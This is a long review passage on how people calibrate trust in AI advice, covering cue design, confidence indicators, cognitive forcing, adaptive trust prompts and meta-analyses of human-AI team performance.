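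Explanations could also describe a system's limits instead of defending its advice. Mehrotra studied explanations that express an AI's integrity, and measured their effects on appropriate trust separately from those on reported trust and usefulness. In the loan example, the officer might read in such an explanation that the model was trained on few self-employed applicants and may be less reliable for them. Suppose she then expects errors in 40% of these cases instead of 20%. With the earlier figures, a check that has a 50% chance of catching an error is now worth $0.20 instead of $0.10. This gives her a reason to examine those applications herself, even though the explanation hasn't made the errors easier to find.

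## Which signs of trustworthiness inform users, and which mislead them?

People may trust an AI more because it offers an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. The explanation then acts as a trustworthiness cue. A badge, a human face, a friendly tone or a row of source icons can have the same effect. Some cues depend on how well the system works, but a designer can add others to any system, even one that works badly.

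### From a badge to a judgment

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) presents MATCH, a model of how cues lead people to trust AI. The model connects an AI's attributes, the ways an interface displays them, and the mental shortcuts people use to interpret the display. The paper illustrates it with HealthChecker, an invented app that suggests diagnoses from a user's symptoms. Suppose a regulator has tested the app, and its opening screen shows the regulator's badge.

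The model starts with the attributes that make an AI worth trusting. For HealthChecker, a diagnostic AI, ability includes how often it is right and whether it is equally accurate for different groups of patients. Its "intention benevolence" covers what its makers built it for and whether they meant to protect privacy. Its "process integrity" is how suitable its diagnostic method is.

Users can't see these attributes directly, so they depend on cues in the interface. Liao and Sundar divide these cues into three groups, which are the AI's output, transparency and interaction. Transparency includes accuracy figures, explanations, documentation and outside audit results, which covers the badge. Interaction includes the app's appearance and what users can do with it, such as change its settings.

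Users can then process the badge systematically, by finding out what the regulator tested and whether the results apply to them. Or they can use a shortcut called the authority heuristic and assume that whatever an authority approves is probably good. People tend to use shortcuts when they lack the knowledge or motivation to look more closely. Liao and Sundar imagine a patient, Eric, who needs a diagnosis a few times a year and is no expert in medicine or AI. He would probably go by the badge. Jessie, a family doctor, can also compare the app's suggestions with her own medical knowledge.

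Eric's shortcut leads him to roughly the right conclusion in a second if the regulator's test was demanding. But if the regulator checked only how the app stores data, he may wrongly take the badge to mean that the diagnoses are accurate.

Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects a relevant attribute of the AI, and it leads the intended users to about the right level of trust. A forged badge fails the first condition. A genuine privacy badge meets the first two but fails the third if a user takes it as evidence of accuracy. Even a genuine accuracy badge can be imprecise. If the pass mark is 80%, an app that is right 81% of the time gets the same badge as one that is right 99% of the time.

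Other shortcuts are less reliable. Liao and Sundar describe an "explainability heuristic", in which people assume a system is capable because it gives explanations. This may be one reason explanations made wrong advice more persuasive in some of the experiments described earlier. A shortcut's reliability also depends on who uses it. People often judge an AI by whether it agrees with them, which is a reasonable test for Jessie but a poor one for Eric.

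MATCH is a conceptual model that Liao and Sundar did not test in an experiment. It is mainly useful for showing where a cue can go wrong between the system and the user.

### Cues that are costly to fake

A dishonest developer can copy any cue that is easy to produce. Liao and Sundar therefore want the industry to favour "expensive" cues, an idea they take from theories of how animals and people signal their qualities. A signal is more believable if those who lack the quality would find it too hard to produce.

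Suppose a certification badge would bring a developer $200,000 in extra sales. A developer whose app already works well pays $50,000 for the audit and gains $150,000. A rival with a poor app would have to spend $500,000 improving it before paying the same $50,000 for the audit, and would lose $350,000. Only the first developer has a financial reason to seek the badge, so users can take it as evidence that an app works well. They could not infer this from a shield icon that either developer could add for $100.

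An expensive cue informs users only if it costs more to produce for a bad system than for a good one. An elegant interface may be expensive, but it costs the same for both. Liao and Sundar also warn that costly cues could put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

Developers also have commercial reasons to use cues that take little effort to produce. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most industry guidelines aim to build users' trust. Only one, Google's PAIR guidebook, gave key considerations for calibrating it.

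Wischnewski and colleagues' distinction between warranted and unwarranted calibration suggests asking of any cue whether a system would lose that cue if the system became less reliable. The table applies this question to some common cues.

| Cue | What a user may conclude | Would a less reliable system lose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certification for accuracy | An authority has approved it | Yes, if the regulator retests it |
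| Other users' ratings | It works for other people | Partly, if users can notice its errors |
| A well-known brand | The maker is competent | Rarely, if the reputation comes from other products |
| Links to sources | It has done its research | Only if someone checks the links |
| A human face or voice | It is like a capable person | No |
| A warm or fluent tone | It understands me | No |
| A promise to perform well | It will do what it promises | No |

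People readily use irrelevant cues to judge trustworthiness. Liao and Sundar cite a survey that asked 2,500 people what they noticed when judging websites, and the most common answer was the look of the design. Designers can't remove every irrelevant cue, since any app has some visual design. But they can make such cues less prominent while users are forming their first opinion, or remind users that the design came from a template.

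### Human likeness and promises

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) distinguishes cognitive trust, which comes from judging an agent's ability and reliability, from affective trust, which comes from warmth, empathy and emotional bonds. A human-like face or voice can affect both, since it can make a system seem warmer and more competent without making it more accurate.

Mehrotra and colleagues' review appears to contradict itself on whether human likeness helps people calibrate their trust. One passage cites a 2012 paper by de Visser and colleagues as finding that it did, because people's compliance with a more human-like aid matched its reliability better. Another cites a 2016 paper by de Visser and colleagues as finding that human-like systems seemed more trustworthy but did not help calibration.

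*Almost Human* (de Visser and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. The advice gradually became less reliable, dropping from 100% to 67%, 50% and finally 0%, according to Mehrotra and colleagues. Trust fell less when the agent was more human-like, especially when there was more uncertainty. De Visser and colleagues call this "trust resilience".

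Resilience can make trust more accurate or less accurate. If the advice is right 67% of the time, and people expect 45% accuracy from the computer and 65% from the avatar, their trust in the avatar is better calibrated. But once the advice is always wrong, any remaining trust is too high, and the avatar's users are more mistaken. The effect is also uncertain, since a replication with 60 people found little evidence of resilience with any agent.

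Other studies give little support to the favourable 2012 result. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Jensen and colleagues found that people saw a more human-like system as more benevolent but did not behave differently towards it. Christoforakos and colleagues found that human-like robots seemed more trustworthy, again with no benefit for calibration.

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* gives a plausible reason why a humanlike appearance may mislead users. The study showed an automated adviser as either a realistic humanoid robot or a camera eye. Its model predicts that people may rate the robot as more trustworthy but will be no better at deciding when to use its advice, because its appearance doesn't help them predict when it will be right.

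Promises have a similar weakness, because an unreliable system can make the same promise as a reliable one. In Albayram and colleagues' pothole experiment, people still adjusted their trust in the aid despite its promises. The researchers measured trust by ratings and by how many images people handed over to the aid. But the useful information came from watching the aid work. Someone who asks a chatbot a single medical question has no record of its performance to compare with its promise.

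### First impressions of sources and confidence labels

A source link lets users check an answer, but it may also reassure users who never open it. *Just Checking* (2025) describes a study by Li and Aral (2025) in which citations made people trust AI-generated content more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. A chatbot can produce an invented citation as easily as a real one, so the mere presence of citations is weak evidence that an answer is reliable.

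The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, aged 16 to 29, valued sources highly. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". But several had found links that were invented or didn't work, and one said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush. They liked designs that showed the relevant excerpt, because this made checking easier.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they checked its answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. About 81% had noticed false or inaccurate answers in the previous month. Most wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure about health (79%) or legal matters (77%), but only 42% thought this important for role-play and games. Almost all (95.4%) were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy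 of AI answers.

The experiment, which involved 5,151 other people, casts doubt on that confidence. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. Some saw a correct answer, while others saw wrong advice to water a snake plant every day, a physics calculation that gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, or a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

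There were six versions of the screen:

- no indicator
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with wording that expressed high or low confidence

The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so these indicators gave no information about whether the answer was right. The table shows the results for participants who saw an indicator. They rated accuracy and trust from 1 to 5, then rated trust again after learning whether the answer was correct.

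| | Rated accuracy before the reveal | Change in trust after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.77 | +0.45 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 | −1.42 |
| High confidence shown | 3.77 | −0.57 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 | −0.41 |

A meaningless sign of high confidence raised an answer's rated accuracy as much as being correct did. Both effects were small, so participants were also poor at recognising errors, including a dangerous dose.

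The design of the indicator mattered a little. Before the reveal, people trusted the chatbot most with confidence labels and next most with source icons, and both scored significantly higher than percentages. People who saw source icons with matching wording gave the highest ratings for how much information they had to judge the answer, even though they saw the icons in a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. They rated this significantly higher than people who saw the confidence bubble did.

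The indicators' effects disappeared once people learned whether the answers were correct, while correctness itself changed their trust by 1.9 standard deviations. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong has no further use for an icon beside it. First impressions still matter, because in everyday use people often aren't told whether an answer is correct and may act on them, for example by taking too much of a drug.

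Trust fell more after high-confidence indicators than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that a confident error breaks an expectation the indicator created, and that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. But the fall was probably larger partly because trust started higher. Cautious indicators can also lead people to reject good advice. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people often rejected correct advice that had a low-confidence label.

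Participants trusted the medical answer least, and confidence indicators seemed to affect their opinion of it less, although people in the survey wanted these indicators most for health. But the experiment used only one question per topic, so it can't separate the effect of the medical topic from the effect of that question. It also measured only opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

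### Friendly wrong answers and a button to check them

Tone is harder to ignore than an icon because it runs through the whole answer. Maggie Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational tone makes people trust false information, and whether a chance to verify it helps. (Maggie Liao is not the Liao who developed MATCH, but Sundar worked on both.)

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question from a set of samples and received a false answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. One group had no verification tool, a second saw a small icon warning that the information might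 be incorrect, a third had to press a verification button before continuing, and a fourth could press one if they wished.

People trusted the more conversational assistant more, even when its claims were absurd. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. If so, the conversational tone removed a doubt that had little to do with whether the claims were true.

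The explanation for this effect is less certain than the effect itself. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, Maggie Liao and Sundar wrote that the conversational style strengthened the "social presence heuristic", a mental shortcut based on the feeling of dealing with another person. Both explanations could be true, but they would suggest slightly different remedies.

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a verification button. Some people had to press it, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. Those who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, so their lower trust is weak evidence that checking caused it. The results from people who had to press the button are better evidence, because the researchers decided who was in that group.

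Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A button that made people suspicious of everything would have looked just as successful as one that helped them tell true answers from false ones. To distinguish these effects, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with some correct answers and see whether people still believed them after checking.

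Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also found that a warm tone made people searching for information with a chatbot agree more often with its incorrect answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Whether they used the tools depended mainly on the person, as some always checked and others never did. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this may be because they were more careful.

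If checking is largely a personal habit, an optional button will mostly help people who already tend to check. The others still see the tone of every answer, so a designer could probably help them more by making the chatbot less warm when it gives factual advice, although some users would like the chatbot less.

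## Do training, forced reflection and adaptive prompts work better than more information?

If checking an AI's answers is largely a habit, clearer confidence scores and better sources will do little for people who never look at them. Designers can instead make people commit to an answer first, interrupt them when they seem to accept too much, or teach them beforehand where the system fails. *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Franklin, 2022) distinguishes nudges, which aim to influence behaviour, from boosts, which aim to build people's own capability. A prompt to slow down is a nudge, and its effect may end when the designer removes it. A lesson on where a system fails is closer to a boost, because the user can apply it without any prompt.

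### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgments. These are examples of cognitive forcing, which makes people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice because they suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation. They thought people form a general view of how good the AI is and then follow or ignore it accordingly. They tested three forms of cognitive forcing:

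- *Answer first.* The participant answers before she sees the AI's suggestion, as in the two-step procedure.
- *Wait.* A message says that the AI is processing the image, and the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
- *Ask to see.* The suggestion stays hidden until the participant clicks a button.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Each participant tried two of the designs. The designs without forcing showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence score when the AI was unsure.

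| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice on both choices | – | 30% | 26% |

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance on the AI for the choice of ingredient, from 64% to 48%. For the two choices together, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Even with forcing, people did much worse than those without AI on the meals the AI got wrong.

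Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the table implies that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% with forcing. These rough estimates suggest that with forcing, people rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. Forcing could still be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than missing a right one.

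The three forms did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show which works best or whether each works on its own.

Participants rated the forced designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but these differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off, because people handled the AI's errors best when they trusted and liked the system least. This correlation is weak evidence that forcing makes users like a design less, since someone who distrusts an AI will probably follow less of its wrong advice under any design.

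The researchers also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing reduced overreliance on the AI when choosing an ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence for unequal benefits is modest. Only the group that enjoyed effortful thinking more liked and trusted the forced designs less, so the researchers suggest that the other group might accept stricter forcing.

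Leaving an explanation unfinished can also force people to think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on the AI's incorrect suggestions. People who make an effort on these tasks have a fair chance of finding the mistake, as they do when an ingredient is visible in a photograph.

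Reflection helped less in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025). In this study, 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally with one of six kinds of support. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of their 203 correct answers, even though they had first answered alone. Neither questions prompting them to reflect on the AI's suggestion nor entering their own confidence significantly improved accuracy. Seeing the AI's confidence did, so information worked better than reflection here. But only 18 people used each kind of support, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

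### Why did answering first backfire?

Spillner and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's advice increased overreliance, compared with seeing the advice immediately. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and used grades and background data to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The advice came from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of the students.

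The odds of following a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for people who answered before seeing the AI's advice as for those who saw it at once. If half of those who saw the advice at once followed a particular wrong prediction, about 61% of those who answered first would follow it. Participants who answered first also took longer over the study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants were more open to the AI's answer after working on their own.

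The apparent conflict with Buçinca and colleagues may arise because the two experiments tested different things. The 16-point fall in overreliance in the meal task is an average over three forms of forcing, and Spillner and colleagues tested only one of them, answering first. That form might have helped less than the average suggests.

The AI's mistakes also differed in how easy they were to see. A participant who looked carefully at a meal could see the rice that the AI had missed. The student data didn't reveal mistakes this way, because a student with good grades may still drop out. Participants couldn't spot the error from the explanations either, since the researchers chose the three facts that best supported each prediction, whether or not it was right. More thought may help people catch visible mistakes but do little about the others, which fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

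The two studies counted overreliance differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. The student task had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong counted as following it, even if they had reached that answer alone. In the meal task, people could make mistakes that differed from the AI's, and did so on about a quarter of the ingredients when the AI was wrong. This difference doesn't explain why answering first made things worse, because the same rule applied to both groups of Spillner's participants.

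Motivation may have mattered too. Buçinca and colleagues offered a $3 bonus to the best performer in each batch of participants, while Spillner and colleagues paid everyone the same. Both results also rest on few errors, on four students in one study and six meals in the other. Researchers could test whether visible mistakes make the difference by running both workflows on one task, with some errors that people can see and others that they can't.

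Spillner and colleagues conclude that the two-step procedure is useful for research but that a one-step design may suit real products better. They also suggest asking users for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose using the most effective forcing methods only on the few decisions where they are likely to help.

### Nudges and second opinions

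A nudge interrupts users less than a forced wait. Naiseh, Al-Mansoori and colleagues, in *Nudging through Friction*, proposed adding friction to AI explanations with prompts such as "You are spending less time than expected in reading the explanation." Mehrotra and colleagues report that such nudges can help users calibrate their trust, but Naiseh and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The prompt also relies on reading time as a sign of attention, so an expert who sees the problem in five seconds would get the same message as someone who skipped the explanation.

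When a second opinion differs from the first, people have a reason to think. Based on two studies, Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the interventions that improve appropriate reliance. They note that people can also ask for a second opinion themselves to see whether the advisers agree.

A second opinion can help more when the advisers make different mistakes. Suppose two AI systems each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent. They will agree on 68% of questions and be right on about 94% of those, so the user can concentrate on the 32% where they disagree. If both systems make exactly the same errors, they will always agree and still be wrong 20% of the time, so the user would become more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

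### Does it help to know the limits in advance?

Training happens before people make decisions, so it doesn't slow down each one. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a study in which Johnson and colleagues trained people to do a task and to work with an autonomous agent. Training that stressed the agent's shortcomings appeared to calibrate people's expectations and trust. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that forcing doctors to think while they decide improves diagnosis more than teaching them about errors of judgment beforehand.

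In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a short introduction to an AI's limits with 418 adults in the UK. Each participant saw the AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy.

One group saw no examples before starting. Three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

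This disclosure had a small and inconsistent effect. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. In three of the six comparisons for trust and four for estimated accuracy, people who learned about the limits differed significantly in calibration from those who saw no examples. On a questionnaire about the system as a whole, the two groups did not differ significantly once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as a general tendency to trust AI. It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident.

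Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. They divided the lesions into five sets, and the set a participant saw explained, on average, about 31% of the variation in how well participants calibrated their trust in individual predictions. The introduction explained only about 3% more.

Part of this contrast comes from how the measures were calculated, since most of the six depended on how well the AI did on the particular set. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, people whose set had an accuracy of 60% would be off by 10 points and those whose set had an accuracy of 73% would be off by 3, even though nobody had noticed any difference in the AI's performance. The gap was much smaller in the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%.

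Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. That isn't surprising, because participants never saw the correct diagnoses, so they couldn't tell how often the AI was right. They made no medical decisions either, so the study can't show whether knowing the AI's limits would have stopped anyone from following bad advice.

### Prompts that respond to the user

Training and forced waits treat everyone alike. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, set out a procedure for prompts that adapt to the user:

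1. Estimate the chance that the system will do the task correctly (P_auto) and the chance that the person would do so alone (P_man).
2. Observe whether the person hands over the task. If she does, infer that she thinks the system is better at it than she is.
3. Look for a mismatch. She is over-trusting if she relies on the system when P_man is higher than P_auto, and under-trusting if she does the task herself when P_auto is higher.
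4. If there is a mismatch, send a cue that prompts her to reconsider, and keep observing.

The procedure never measures her trust directly. Suppose a drone is right 50% of the time and she is right 80%. If she thinks the drone is right 85% of the time and she is right 75%, she will hand over the task and get a cue. If she instead thinks the drone is right 70% of the time, she still overestimates it by 20 points, but she will do the task herself and get no cue, because her mistake doesn't affect her choice.

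Okamura and Yamada tested this with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road or inspected a picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. A display always showed the drone's current reliability. Four groups also got a cue if they let the drone inspect during the storm and had done the same at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The table gives results for the good weather and for the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints, when cues could appear.

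| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea." | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue could see the storm, hear the thunder and read the drone's reliability on the screen, but they did not inspect significantly more checkpoints by hand. All four groups with cues did. Only the written message led to significantly more manual inspection during the storm than no cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it referred to the choice people had just made. The experiment is good evidence that a well-timed prompt can change behaviour when a permanent display doesn't.

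The evidence that people made better decisions is weaker. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant, although people who saw the message were significantly better at telling damaged road from intact road. A benefit to accuracy is plausible, because people were right on about 86% of manual inspections in the storm. Inspecting 63% of checkpoints by hand should therefore give an accuracy of about 73%, and inspecting 22% should give about 58%, which is close to the results in the table. But the analysis included only 116 of the 194 people who took part, because the rest steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

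The cues were also always right, because the researchers controlled the weather and knew when the drone was worse than a person. Anyone who obeyed the message would have done better, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants reconsidered the drone's reliability or only learned to do what the message implied. It also tested only over-trust.

### What happens when the system misreads the user?

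In everyday use, a system has to estimate its own reliability, the user's skill and what her behaviour means, and it can be wrong about all three. Because automation is faster or less tiring, people may hand over a task they could do better themselves. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge this and suggest multiplying the person's skill by a number below 1 when she has a reason not to do the task herself. With a multiplier of 0.6, someone who is right 80% of the time would be treated as right 48% of the time, and the system would stop urging her to take over from a drone that is right 50% of the time. But the designer would have to find the right multiplier by experiment.

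A prompt shown at the wrong time can make decisions worse. In good weather, the drone was right 90% of the time and people about 81% of the time. If the message had appeared then and raised manual inspection by 41 percentage points compared with no cue, as it did in the storm, accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points, a small loss compared with the gain of about 15 points in the storm. But if the system were right 95% of the time and the user 60%, the same mistake would lower accuracy by about 14 points.

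Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to run the full procedure in a chatbot. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. Without their knowledge, a researcher added flaws to some answers, corrected others and recorded these changes. The software scored the chatbot's trustworthiness and the user's trust, both from 0 to 1. The trust score depended mainly on whether the user accepted the answers, and less on her ratings. If the two scores differed by more than 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software showed a warning.

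The software classed all 15 participants as under-trusting before they had asked the chatbot anything. It compared the chatbot's starting score of 0.925, taken from a general benchmark of the underlying language model, with users' starting scores from a questionnaire, which averaged 0.658. With a threshold of 0.07, a user needed an average questionnaire rating of about 6.1 out of 7 to count as well calibrated. Participants averaged 5.0, a fairly positive inclination to trust the chatbot. When the software classed users as under-trusting, it showed them a message that the system generally performed well and that they could rely on it, which could be harmful advice for someone about to receive a flawed legal answer.

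Timing caused another error. The chatbot's score fell as soon as the researcher added a flaw, but the participant's score could fall only after she read and rated the answer. In one session, the software recorded its largest over-trust gap before the participant had seen the flawed answer. After the participant rated it, the trust score fell from 0.876 to 0.650.

Some of the planned responses were also unsuited to the problem. The designers meant the chatbot to respond to over-trust by explaining its uncertainty and limits, but it mostly gave explanations that added context. These raised the user's trust score on three of four occasions and narrowed the gap between that score and the chatbot's on only one. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six occasions, but mainly because each correction automatically raised the chatbot's score, so this result is not evidence that users became better at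 judging the chatbot.

The warnings did little on their own. The user's trust score stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps where the software warned of over-trust. One reason may be that the software would have detected a mismatch on 103 of 144 steps at the intended thresholds, so a warning gave users little information about the answer in front of them.

Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of their design, not of its effects on users. It had 15 participants, and a researcher chose when to intervene, so it can't establish whether any response improved trust. They recommend that the next version start from evidence about the task at hand, or leave the user's state undefined until it has enough. They also want it to record whether a mismatch arose because the user misjudged the system or because the system's assessment of itself was wrong, since the gap between two scores doesn't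 show which.

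## Which interventions work best when the evidence is put together?

No experiment described so far compared all of these interventions on one task. Any ranking therefore has to come from reviews and meta-analyses, which combine experiments that differed in many ways besides the intervention.

### What do the reviews conclude?

Mehrotra and colleagues report that making a system more transparent, or prompting users to think harder, often made trust more appropriate but did not improve the joint performance of person and AI. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, for example, people given cognitive forcing followed fewer wrong suggestions but still did worse than the AI alone. Cues that respond to over-trust or under-trust could also help users calibrate their trust without making the team perform better.

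Wischnewski and colleagues also found mixed results. Cues about a system's uncertainty increased people's workload in some studies but not others, and unreliable cues led to over-trust. Reliability figures that changed with the system worked better than fixed ones. Feedback on performance had positive effects in three of the studies they cite and no effect on calibration in a fourth.

Raees and Papangelis' tally of seven positive influences, five negative ones and six studies with no explicit effect has very few studies behind each intervention:

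- *Positive:* second opinions (two studies), cognitive forcing (one), explanations that reason deductively (one), and changes to the effort of checking an answer (one, the maze experiments).
- *No effect:* explanations that use examples (three studies), explanations that list features (two), and showing the AI's uncertainty (one).

One of the two studies of second opinions, by Chiang and colleagues, compared groups with individuals, which is different from giving one person a second piece of advice. The entry for uncertainty comes from a single study of income predictions, so it is weak evidence that showing uncertainty never works. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with hedges, which isn't among the 22 studies, the phrase "I'm not sure" did change what people accepted.

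### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of how well people and AI perform together. The search for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers. To qualify, an experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. This left 106 experiments from 74 papers. Many experiments tested several designs or outcomes, so the analysis includes 370 effect sizes.

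People working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 points, working with the AI would add about 6 points to people's scores but leave them about 2 points below the better of the two alone.

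How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Cabrera and colleagues found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

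Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI on it. There may also be a simpler reason. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in their study, and someone who falls back on her own answer when in doubt loses little accuracy if she is usually right, but a lot if the AI is usually right.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse by 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, but better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

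Neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its advice accounted for the differences between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers pay less attention to both and instead study how to divide work between people and AI. But at that point only three experiments had given the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

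Explanations and confidence scores may still have an effect, because the finding compares experiments that used them with others that did not, and these experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation in results, so a small benefit would be hard to detect among the real differences between the experiments. Haag compared advice with and without explanations within the same studies and found a small benefit of 0.09 standard deviations.

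### Did the experiments let people learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues offered a more hopeful reading of the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (December 2025). They found that participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice and without ever learning whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on outcomes.

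Feedback seemed to help when the AI also explained its advice. With both explanations and feedback, people working with the AI outperformed the better of person or AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. The gain is uncertain because its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, but the evidence that the two results differ is stronger. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

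This is plausible. Suppose a loan officer sees which facts moved each of a model's estimates and later learns which borrowers repaid. She may notice that the model goes wrong whenever it gives a lot of weight to a short time in the current job. She needs the outcomes to tell which estimates were wrong, and the explanations make it easier to see what those estimates had in common.

But only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped people. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and explanations still had no significant advantage over a confidence score.

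The published version, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. Berger and colleagues call learning "promising" instead of "crucial" in the title, and they say that only experiments that vary feedback directly can show whether it causes the improvement. They also note that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback, which is a serious limit outside the laboratory. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

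### What changes when the AI is usually better?

The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, asked the same questions about generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read papers and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes.

People with generative AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) than the better of people alone and AI alone. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, and it shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out unusual experiments. The estimate comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because most researchers did not measure how well the AI did alone.

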